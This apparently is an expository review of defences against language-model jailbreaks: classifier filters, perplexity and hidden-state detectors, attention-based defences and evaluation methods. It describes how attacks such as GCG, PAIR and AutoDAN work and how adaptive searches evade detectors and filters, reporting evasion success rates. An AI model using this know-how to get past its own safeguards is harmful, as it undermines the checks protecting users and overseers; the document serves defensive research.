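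Anthropic attributes the limited damage to what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that poses little danger. The margin doesn't depend on knowing the attack, and should help against new techniques that get only slightly past the boundary. It would not help against a universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

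Anthropic's repair was to train a new classifier specifically on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier now blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how well it would block an unfamiliar attack. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

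Wide safety margins make a model less useful to scientists. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA's hardest set, but only 55.56% if refusals count as wrong answers. At launch, the model's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Handovers to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

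This was a change to the definition of harm, and it shows the practical advantage of writing that definition down. It also shows that much of a filter's apparent strength can come from a broad definition, because a filter that blocks nearly all of biology can block questions about weapons without being good at telling them from questions about vaccines.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that had earlier tested some of Anthropic's classifiers, published the most useful outside comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a strategy that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 to cover every domain for xAI's Grok 4.5, and under $300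 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such strategy for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The four models differ in their refusal training as well as their filters, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to filtering. The attacks were also new combinations of familiar parts, which makes them a milder test than a wholly new technique. FAR.AI based its estimates on an attacker who makes little effort to learn from failures. On some of the models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

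## Can a detector recognise jailbreaks without having been shown any?

Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on disguising techniques taken from known jailbreaks. Other detectors are designed to work without any examples of jailbreaks, on the assumption that a jailbreak differs measurably from an ordinary prompt, either in its wording or in the internal representations it produces.

Perplexity filters, which date from 2023, rely on the wording. The perplexity of a text of T tokens is

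exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) ),

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The tokens in a GCG suffix rarely follow one another in real text, so they might have probabilities nearer 1/5,000, for a perplexity of 5,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt and another that measures it ten tokens at a time, so that a long ordinary request can't mask a short strange suffix. The researchers set the second filter's threshold without attack examples, using the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in a collection of plain harmful requests. Both filters caught every machine-optimised prompt and let every plain request through, although they could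 also block some harmless prompts. When the researchers changed GCG to also favour low perplexity, it succeeded less often than harmful requests sent without any attack.

That shows only that GCG is bad at writing fluent text, and an adaptive attacker can use a different method. The filter that Pratap and colleagues tested on fluent jailbreaks missed all 346 successful ones, and changing the threshold made no difference. They blame the filter's deployment more than its design, since it still does what its inventors built it to do.

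### Learning from requests in plain view

Most later detectors read the model's internal representations instead. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a task called zero-shot jailbreak detection. The detector is trained on labelled examples of benign and plainly harmful prompts, then tested on other benign prompts and on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in templates it has never seen. It has to learn to recognise some feature of a plain request for a bomb recipe that is still present when the same request is placed inside a computer program. This can work only if the disguise that prevents a refusal leaves some trace of the request elsewhere in the model.

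Existing detectors did badly when they had not been shown any jailbreaks. JBShield, which normally needs jailbreaks for calibration, averaged 50.4% accuracy on Llama 3 8B, about the same as guessing. Lin and colleagues' own detector, ALERT, strengthens the signal in three steps.

The team first chose a layer by measuring how much the hidden states for benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts differed at each one. The differences were largest in the third and fourth layers, and the team chose the fourth.

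The second step is to choose which numbers to read within that layer. Part of each layer computes two lists of numbers, called context features and gating features, and multiplies them together item by item. A large number in one list often meets a small number in the other, so the product can hide a signal that both lists contain. ALERT therefore reads the lists before the multiplication. Lin and colleagues justify this with a score for each feature i and each type of prompt p:

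RD(i, p) = |mean of i over type p − mean of i over harmful prompts| / standard deviation of i over harmful prompts.

Suppose a feature averages 2.0 on harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.8 on jailbreaks and 1.0 on benign prompts. Its jailbreak score is 0.4 and its benign score is 2. A classifier that uses this feature to separate harmful prompts from benign ones will tend to put jailbreaks on the harmful side. Among the 200 best features in each list, the jailbreak scores all stayed below 1, while many of the benign scores exceeded it. In the ordinary hidden states, even the benign scores stayed below 1.

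The third step reduces the influence of the template. ALERT compares each token's features with the averages for benign and harmful training prompts, and gives less weight to tokens that are far from both. The weights are proportional to exp(−distance), so three tokens at distances of 1, 1 and 4 receive about 49%, 49% and 2% of the weight. Two small classifiers, one for each list of features, then score the weighted average, and ALERT averages their scores.

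The second step matters most. Against AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent jailbreak templates, accuracy on Llama 3 was 49% with none of the steps. Adding the first step left it at 49%, adding the second raised it to 94%, and adding the third raised it to 98%. Across three attacks and three sets of requests, ALERT's accuracy averaged 96.3% on Llama 3 8B, 94.4% on Mistral 7B and 90.0% on Vicuna 7B. The next most accurate method on each model averaged between 56% and 80%.

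ALERT's classifiers were not trained on jailbreaks, but the attacks used to test them were not strictly unseen. Its designers examined jailbreaks when choosing the features and devising the token weights. They also used AutoDAN to choose the layer and then tested the detector on AutoDAN. The detector did about as well on the other two attacks, so the choice of layer probably wasn't tailored to AutoDAN.

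Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. Lin and colleagues report a second score, F1, which ignores the benign prompts that the detector correctly lets through, so comparing the two scores shows roughly how the errors split between missed jailbreaks and false alarms. For CodeChameleon on Llama 3, with requests from StrongREJECT, the scores fit a detector that caught all of about 64 jailbreaks but flagged 7 of about 64 benign prompts. That would be a false-positive rate of 11%, despite an accuracy of 94.5%.

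### Following a prompt through the layers

A detector that reads only one layer gives an adaptive attacker a fixed target. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) follows the prompt's representation through every layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* argues that a jailbreak's representation tends to lie near those of openly malicious prompts in some layers, then drift towards those of benign prompts as the disguise takes effect. A benign prompt's representation should stay near those of other benign prompts in every layer.

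MTK compares each new prompt with a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, finds the ten nearest benign ones and averages their positions in the list. If the ten nearest references are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 40 malicious references come first and the ten benign ones follow, it is 45.5. This gives one number per layer, which depends on the order of the benign and malicious references but not on how far away they are. An anomaly detector trained only on sequences of these numbers from benign prompts then flags unusual sequences.

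The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. MTK averaged 0.940 over ten attacks and four models, and had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and flagged only 2% of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from OR-Bench. However, 200 of its benign reference prompts also came from OR-Bench, so it had been given examples of that style. Giving other detectors similar examples usually reduced their false alarms too, but often made them miss more jailbreaks.

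AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, supplied some of the malicious reference prompts and all the requests behind the test jailbreaks, so MTK might have recognised familiar requests inside new jailbreaks. In another experiment in the paper, the malicious references came only from a different dataset. AUROC on Llama 2 then ranged from 0.818 to 0.929 depending on the benign references, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 when the malicious references came only from AdvBench. The choice of reference prompts matters, but overlap with AdvBench doesn't seem to explain the results.

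The other concern is that some of the attacks varied little. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that the published prompts for SAA, one of the ten attacks, all share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so a high score on SAA is little evidence of how well a detector would do on other requests. The paper therefore builds a replacement with 850 different requests.

### Getting past the model and the detector

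As an attacker has to get past both the model and the detector, the MTK experiments report evasion success:

evasion success = attack success × (1 − detection rate).

The researchers attacked each detector with a version of GCG that also tried to lower that detector's score. Against HiddenDetect, which measures how closely the hidden states match a refusal, the attack worked on Llama 2 81% of the time and the detector caught 4% of attempts. Evasion success, the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of attempts the detector missed, was 78%. Against MTK, the attack worked 72% of the time and the detector caught 76% of attempts, so evasion success was about 17%.

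The formula assumes that the detector catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often. Of 100 attempts against MTK, 72 worked and 24 escaped detection. Any number of those 24 could be among the 72 that worked, so the true share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. It would be near the top of that range if the prompts most likely to work also look the most ordinary.

The attackers also faced a trade-off between evading detection and making the attack succeed. In one series of attacks, putting almost all the weight on evasion reduced the detection rate to 29%, but attack success fell to 21%, for an evasion success of 15%. No setting raised evasion success above 19%. GCG needs gradients, which MTK's ranks don't have, so as a substitute the researchers had GCG pull the hidden states towards the benign references and, in one version, push them away from the malicious ones.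 The MTK experiments didn't include a search that relies only on whether each attempt succeeds, which needs no gradients. Searches of that kind broke many of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study.

### Neither ordinary nor openly harmful

*Revisiting JBShield*, which showed how to evade the original JBShield, also proposes a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. It measures the cosine between this direction and the hidden state of each of the last five tokens at layers 18, 25 and 32, which gives 15 numbers per prompt.

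From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, it learns the usual range of these numbers for each group and how they vary together. It then computes a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance from each group. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With 15 numbers, it also takes account of their correlations, so a combination of values can be unusual even if each value is common. The score is the smaller of the two distances,

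M(x) = min( d_harmless(x), d_harmful(x) ),

and a prompt is flagged when M(x) exceeds a threshold. A plain request for a bomb recipe gets a low score, because it closely resembles other harmful requests, and RTV leaves the model to refuse it. The detector flags only prompts that fit neither group.

The attack that had beaten JBShield produced such prompts. Their median score was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for each of the two ordinary groups. At a 5% false-positive rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts, and at 1% it caught 133 (81.1%). But the researchers designed RTV after studying how this attack changes the hidden states, so the attack was not really unseen. A better test is RTV's performance, without recalibration, on nine standard attacks with 50 prompts each.

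| Attack on Llama 3 8B | JBShield, calibrated on jailbreaks (% correct) | RTV, no jailbreaks in calibration (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | 100 | 100 |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 97 | 100 |
| Puzzler | 99 | 100 |
| Zulu (translation) | 99 | 100 |
| Base64 | 97 | 100 |
| IJP (jailbreaks collected from the web) | 91 | 96 |
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |

RTV detected the encoded, translated and split-up requests perfectly, but missed more than a quarter of AutoDAN's prompts and two fifths of PAIR's. PAIR's rewordings sound natural, and they seem to look natural inside the model as well. RTV therefore shares some of the perplexity filter's weakness, even though it examines the inside of the model rather than the text. JBShield did better on both attacks, but it had an unrealistic advantage because it calibrates on examples of each attack and requires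 the defender to know which one is coming.

The researchers also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield, which succeeded on 53.4%. The attacker has conflicting aims, because suppressing refusal tends to move the 15 numbers away from their usual values for harmless requests. But the successful attempts took an average of 181 steps out of a possible 600, so a few requests seem easy to disguise. These attacks could only add a suffix, so the 7% doesn't show how often an adapted version of PAIR would succeed. PAIR already gets past RTV 42% of the time without being adapted.

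### What fifteen attack examples add

If plain harmful requests are enough to train a good defence, collecting jailbreaks may be unnecessary. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, tested this directly with a defence that changes the model's behaviour instead of raising an alarm. It acts on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights alone, picks 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by

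α = exp( log 5 · tanh(s) ),

where s is a score that a small trained function computes from the head's own internal state. As tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 1/5 and 5, so the defence can turn a head down or up by as much as a factor of five. Training chooses the heads and the scoring functions together, to make refusals likely on harmful prompts and normal answers likely on benign ones.

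The team trained versions of the defence on 15 harmful and 15 benign prompts, varying only the type of harmful prompt. They tested each version on five models with nine sets of 235 harmful prompts. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Harmful prompts in training | All nine test sets rejected (%) | Human-written jailbreaks rejected (%) | PAIR rejected (%) | *Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%)* |
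|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2 | 57.2 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| GCG only | 97.2 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 11.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| Equal mix of all three | 96.6 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 10.1 |

Training on plain requests alone gave a rejection rate of 96.44%, and training on a mix of plain requests and attack examples gave 96.58%. The difference is about 15 prompts out of 10,575, so the attack examples seem to have added almost nothing. Obidov and colleagues present this as evidence that the defence generalises to attacks it has not seen.

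The overall averages are a poor guide to whether a detector can recognise jailbreaks it hasn't been shown, because the test attacks were so alike. Six of the nine sets contain token strings found by GCG and similar search programs, and a seventh contains plain requests with no attack. Only the other two sets, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, contain fluent attacks. None of the sets is devoted to ciphers, translation or multi-turn conversations.

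The right examples did help against the fluent attacks. PAIR succeeded 6.2% of the time against the version trained on plain requests, but 1.5% of the time against the version trained on human-written jailbreaks, although neither was trained on PAIR. The mix did worst on human-written jailbreaks, even though five of its fifteen harmful examples were of that kind. With so few examples, the particular prompts chosen may matter as much as their type. The experiment shows that training on plain requests can work surprisingly well, but not that attack examples are worthless. Even the version trained on plain requests benefited indirectly from attack examples, because the team had tuned the method's settings on a validation set that included GCG and human-written jailbreaks.

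Obidov and colleagues also let PAIR revise its prompts against a defended model trained only on plain requests. PAIR's average success rate rose from 6.2% to 18.5%, compared with 51.1% on the undefended models, so the defence still stopped most attempts.

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related defence on a more varied set of seven attacks, including ciphers, translation and role-play. TERM compares how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens when reading the prompt and when writing its response. If attention stays unusually diffuse during writing, TERM shrinks or reverses the change that one layer makes to the representation. It needs no training and no examples of refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 38.1% to 97.0%, and from 0% to 99% for ciphers. Over-refusal fell from 5.6% to 1.4%.

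The benefit depended heavily on the model. On Qwen 3 8B, the share of failed attacks rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%, and ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task, still worked 86% of the time. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models that are now old. The tests of ALERT, MTK and RTV used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and RTV's used only Llama 3 8B. Three of the five models in the AttentionSwitch tests date from 2023, and the newest, Gemma 3 27B, dates from 2025. The newest model in the TERM tests, Qwen 3.5 9B, resisted 94.6% of the attacks without TERM and 95.6% with it. These standard attacks leave a newer model little room to improve, so tests that use them can't show whether such a defence would help against the attacks that still work on that model.

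### One jailbreak in ten thousand

The detection tests mostly used roughly equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts, but real traffic contains far fewer jailbreaks. If a share π of prompts are jailbreaks, and a detector has a detection rate D and a false-positive rate F, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

πD / ( πD + (1 − π)F ).

RTV detects 81.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million prompts contain 100 jailbreaks, of which RTV would catch about 81. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or 9,999, so only about one alarm in 124 would be genuine. Perfect detection would barely help, because 9,999 of 10,099 alarms would still be false. With MTK's 95% detection at a 5% false-positive rate, about one alarm in 530 would be genuine. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), which also kept jailbreaks out of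 its detector's training data, accepts an even higher rate. It sets its threshold to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts and calls that standard. XSTest's prompts are unusually hard to tell from harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but it would have to be very much lower for most alarms to be genuine.

RTV would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008% for half its alarms to be genuine. Its test used only 200 prompts without a jailbreak, so even the 1% figure depends on one or two of those prompts. Measuring a rate of 0.008% would take tens of thousands of harmless prompts, preferably from real conversations.

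A high false-positive rate matters less if an alarm only triggers a closer look, as in Anthropic's final system. In the example, a second check that cleared 99% of the false alarms would leave about 100 of them alongside at most 81 genuine ones. To do that, the second check would have to make different mistakes from the first, and it could not catch the 19 jailbreaks that the first missed.

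## What do tests on unseen attacks show?

ALERT, MTK and RTV did well on jailbreaks that were absent from their training data. Such a jailbreak may be a new prompt that uses an old technique, or a new technique applied to a familiar harmful request. The table orders five kinds of test from weakest to strongest, by how far the test attacks can differ from what the defender already has.

| Test | What is new to the defence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
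|---|---|---|---|
| New samples from known sources | The individual prompts | The defence has not just memorised its examples | Any other technique or source |
| Held-out attack | One technique | Protection extends to at least one other technique | Techniques less like those in training |
| Held-out dataset | The source, with its requests, style and formatting | The defence does not rely on quirks of its training sources | Attacks that nobody has put in a dataset |
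| Attacks published after a cutoff date | Whatever people came up with in the meantime | The defence ages slowly | Attackers who respond to this defence |
| Adaptive attacker | Prompts made to defeat this defence | The defence survived the search that the testers ran | A better search |

All five tests need attacks that work when the defence is switched off. Mia and colleagues argue that a defence should get credit only for what it adds to the model's own refusals, because recent models already resist many of the attacks that older studies used.

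### New prompts from familiar sources

The weakest test is usually cross-validation. Researchers shuffle their prompts, split them into, say, five parts, train a detector on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. A detector that had only memorised its examples would fail, but every test prompt closely resembles prompts in the training data, with the same templates, kinds of request and formatting. In Dai and colleagues' terms, cross-validation measures the sample gap but not the threat-model gap.

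Scores are often high when the test uses familiar attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes on models' hidden states to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. Half the attempts in their data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new attempts that used familiar attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three open models and at least 70% of the time for two others.

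### Leaving out an attack

Kirch and colleagues also ran a harder test in the same study. To build their dataset, they had applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Most methods rarely worked, with a median success rate between 2% and 26% depending on the model. For the harder test, they took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine, and tested the probes on the tenth, repeating this for each method in turn.

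Average accuracy on the attack left out of training was usually under 70%, and only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. Accuracy often fell below the guessing baseline. A probe that had learnt nothing useful would match the baseline, so one that does worse has probably learnt a feature that goes with success in the training attacks but with failure in the new one. The exception was a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, which the team describes as lacking safety fine-tuning. Its probes were consistently more accurate on unseen attacks.

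Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This may be compatible with the high scores of detectors such as ALERT, because the two kinds of classifier have different tasks. ALERT looks for a harmful request under the disguise, and the request may leave much the same trace whichever disguise the attacker picks. Kirch and colleagues' probes had to predict whether the disguise would work, which depends much more on the disguise itself. Their result is from 2024 and covers models with at most 8 billion parameters, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a probe trained on nine attacks will work on a tenth.

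What a test on a held-out attack can show depends on which attack the testers leave out. Holding out PAIR while training on TAP would prove little, since both use a language model to reword requests. The testers also already know the attack they hold out, and may have used it to pick a layer or a threshold, as ALERT did with AutoDAN. The test changes only the technique, so if the same requests appear in training under other disguises, a detector can do well by recognising the requests.

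### Leaving out a dataset

Holding out a whole dataset from training changes the attack technique, the requests and the formatting all at once. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts this way. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and harmless text such as office emails. He merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. For each of these, he trained a probe on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out.

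Fomin's main measure, as in the MTK experiments, is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a malicious prompt higher than a harmless one. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks the detector catches against the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags as its threshold varies. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. This means it ranked about one malicious-harmless pair in 250 the wrong way round in the first test and about one in 11 in the second.

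The score also fell on three other models, from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen 3.5 4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen 3.5 2B. Results for individual datasets varied far more. On Llama, the probe flagged 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It also caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the Qwen 3.5 2B probe caught none of them.

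A detector can score well in cross-validation by learning where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source often reveals the correct label. For example, every prompt from the Enron dataset, a collection of office emails, was harmless, so a detector could classify them all correctly by recognising their formatting. To test whether sources were recognisable, Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's hidden states. It was right 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many parts that are easier to interpret.

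He then looked for features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. Let w_j be the weight that the full detector gives to feature j, and w_j^(−i) its weight after retraining without dataset i. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 in the full detector to 0.1 after one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.05. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the share on Llama ranges from 14% to 56% under other reasonable choices.

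So the detectors partly learn to recognise datasets, but it is less clear that this causes the drop in score. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector changed its score by only 0.1 points out of 100, apparently because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcut features cause the drop. The drop also appeared on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. On one with equal numbers of each, accuracy was 94.5% when the detector had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the sources of their training data did not eliminate the drop.

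Testing on unseen data matters just as much for harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran MTK on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK flagged 11.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts on Llama 3 and between 23.6% and 27.2% on three other models. A new threshold based on real traffic brought false alarms closer to the target, but the detectors then missed a large share of the attacks in some families, including families on which their AUROC was high.

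A detector can have a high AUROC for an attack and still miss every instance of it when false alarms must be kept low. Suppose that all the prompts from one attack score higher than 90% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 10%. The AUROC for that attack is 0.9, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless prompts is above every attack prompt's score, so the detector catches none of them. *Beyond AUROC* therefore recommends reporting the detection rate for each attack family at a stated, low false-alarm rate.

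A test that leaves out whole datasets can still be too easy if the remaining ones were built with the same methods as the missing one, or needlessly hard if the missing one looks nothing like real traffic. Fomin also states that such a test does not measure robustness to an adaptive attacker, because none of the prompts were written to evade his detector.

### Waiting for new attacks

In the tests so far, a researcher decides which attacks count as unseen. A cutoff date removes that choice, because the defender trains on everything available up to that date and is tested on attacks devised afterwards.

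In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on data from February to December 2023. They gathered 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, each with a date. Many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. To imitate what a chatbot would have received on a given day, they drew jailbreaks from the site in proportion to their votes at the time.

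A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, and nine months later it missed 5.5%. It still caught almost 19 in 20, so new jailbreaks in 2023 seem to have resembled older ones fairly closely. Piet and colleagues also found that the change was gradual enough for a detector to keep up by retraining on its own verdicts, without new human labels.

The test's design may partly explain the slow decline. Votes accumulate, so a jailbreak that was popular in spring would still have turned up in the autumn sample, and the miss rate on the new jailbreaks alone was probably higher than 5.5%. The team also limited the main data to handwritten prompts that worked in a single turn and could be reused for many requests. This excluded suffix searches such as GCG, which appeared in July 2023, during the test period.

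Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector. The people posting to JailbreakChat were responding to the safety training of commercial chatbots, so a dated test captures some adaptation, but to other companies' defences. Once a detector is in use, attackers whose prompts it blocks will try something else, so the attacks of the following months will depend on the detector in a way that no archive can reproduce.

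### An average can hide the attack that works

Every test described so far reports an average over a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work.

Suppose a defence blocks each of 20 strategies 95% of the time, so the average attack success rate is 5%. If the strategies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works on a given request is

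1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Someone who tries all 20 will therefore succeed about 64% of the time. The average is accurate, but it is the success rate of an attacker who tries only one strategy, chosen at random.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. Together, the 20 strategies would cover only 5% of requests if they all worked on the same ones, but every request if each worked on a different 5%. The MixAT experiments give a rough idea of how much real attacks overlap. Against PAP-AT, the model trained on persuasive rewordings, the five attacks reported earlier succeeded 27% of the time on average. If they had been independent, at least one would have worked on about 85% of requests. At least one of the tested attacks actually worked on 77.5%, so the attacks overlapped somewhat, but the combined rate was still nearly three times the average.

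Some overlap is expected because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran one attack three times on an undefended model, each time from a different random start. It succeeded on largely the same requests each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. In their statistical model of all the results, with and without defences, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in success. An attacker may therefore do much better or much worse than 64%, depending on how easy the request is to get answered.

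A defender can report the worst case over a set of attacks, as the MixAT paper did, but the result covers only those attacks. The remaining option is to have someone search for a prompt that gets past the defence.

### Letting the attacker respond

Nasr and colleagues did this for twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of attack prompts or general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. The team's attacks all followed the same cycle of proposing a prompt, scoring the result, selecting the most promising attempts and using them to write the next ones. Some used gradients, some used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, some used an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the variations, and some were carried out by people. For each defence, the team chose the approach that seemed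 most likely to work, and checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | above 95 |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95 |
| | RPO | 98 |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100 |
| | StruQ | 100 |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90 |
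| | PIGuard | 71 |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | above 80 |
| | MELON | 95 |

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so they warn against ranking them by these figures. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's, which is not quite the same as an attack success rate.

The human attackers took part in a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges where the team could compare the two, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. A challenge counted as beaten if any participant beat it, so the 100% doesn't mean that a typical participant did better than the search.

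The totals are limited evidence about jailbreaks, because only two of the twelve defences, circuit breakers and RPO, faced jailbreak attacks. The other ten faced prompt injections, and the human participants also worked only on prompt injections. The two problems have much in common, but a filter against weapons recipes has harmful content to find, while a filter against injections has to recognise an instruction that doesn't belong in a document and may look entirely innocent. None of the twelve defences was a filter like those Anthropic builds from a written account of harm.

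Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt, so other defences might gain less from secrecy. Even against MELON, most of the attacker's success came from persistent searching.

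Adaptive tests are much better at showing that a defence is weak than that it is strong, because one reliable attack proves weakness, whereas a failed search may just have been a poor one. Nasr and colleagues write that such a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Anthropic's bounty programme illustrates the risk, since outside experts found universal jailbreaks in a system on which paid volunteers had found none.

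### How much did the testers' advantages matter?

One objection is that few attackers work under such favourable conditions. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the attacking model had no safety training and could revise each prompt over five rounds in 32 separate sessions per target, for up to 160 attempts. When the search program attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Participants in the competition could watch the target's reasoning and tool use as it worked. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has none of these advantages and might lose their account well before making 160 attempts.

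Nasr and colleagues largely accept the point. They say they studied whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They concede that filters are useful for stopping "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Their figures of 90% and above are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

Some of the rise from near zero may also come from making more attempts. An earlier study reported that Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests when asked each one once. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same requests to the model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made its choice of words more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Not all the requests were really harmful (one asked how to use adult dating apps successfully), but the effect of repetition is clear. Comparing one try with a fixed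 attack to 160 tries with an adaptive one therefore mixes the effect of adapting with the effect of trying again.

Giving every attack the same budget would help to separate the two. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares defences singly and in combination, limits every attack to the same number of queries. An estimate of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, such as FAR.AI's, is arguably even more useful, because a developer can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend.

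However, the objection does not apply to defences that fail against attacks that were not adapted to them, as those in the audit of public prompts did. Pratap and colleagues argue that when a defence's assumptions fail against off-the-shelf attacks, the result can't be attributed to an unrealistically strong opponent.

Skilled attackers can also share their work. JailbreakChat existed so that people with no particular skill could copy prompts others had discovered. A prompt that took one person weeks to find may then take the next person no effort to use, at least until the developer notices and blocks it. The best attacker's resources therefore matter most for reusable jailbreaks, and much less for prompts that work on a single request.

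### Re-tests in 2026

Alotaibi and Ahmed re-tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, giving the attacker knowledge of each one. Their main target was Vicuna 7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. They chose it because a defence would rarely have a chance to fail on a model that refuses nearly everything. The table shows three of the safeguards. The perplexity filter and the probe were set to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

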